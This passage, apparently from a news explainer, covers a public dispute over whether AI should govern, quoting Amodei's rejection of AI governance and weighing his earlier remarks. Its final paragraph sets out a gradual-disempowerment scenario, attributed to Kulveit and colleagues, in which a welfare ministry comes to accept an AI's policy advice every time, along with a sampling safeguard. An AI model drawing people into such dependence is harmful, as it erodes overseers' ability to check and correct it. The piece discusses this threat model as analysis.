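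Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to attribute the idea to him and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people have defended autocracy since antiquity as faster and more decisive, and that the argument against it "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating that AI should be just a tool without "actually doing anything different in their products".

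His critics could point to his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", and in February 2026 he told The New York Times that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The 2024 remark was a prediction, not a recommendation. In his post, Amodei distinguishes AI that runs the world from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and the February remark fits the second kind.

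On the question as Axios put it, the three men agree in public, but they have not settled where a task ends and governing begins. Suppose a welfare office lets AI decide claims, which is a task. The AI soon becomes the best source of information on the cases, so the minister asks it where to set the income limit and accepts its advice 500 times out of 500. Kulveit and colleagues expect governance to be handed over this way, through steps that are each reasonable and without anyone voting for it. The ministry could guard against this by having officials decide a random sample of cases without AI, so that somebody could still tell when the advice was wrong.
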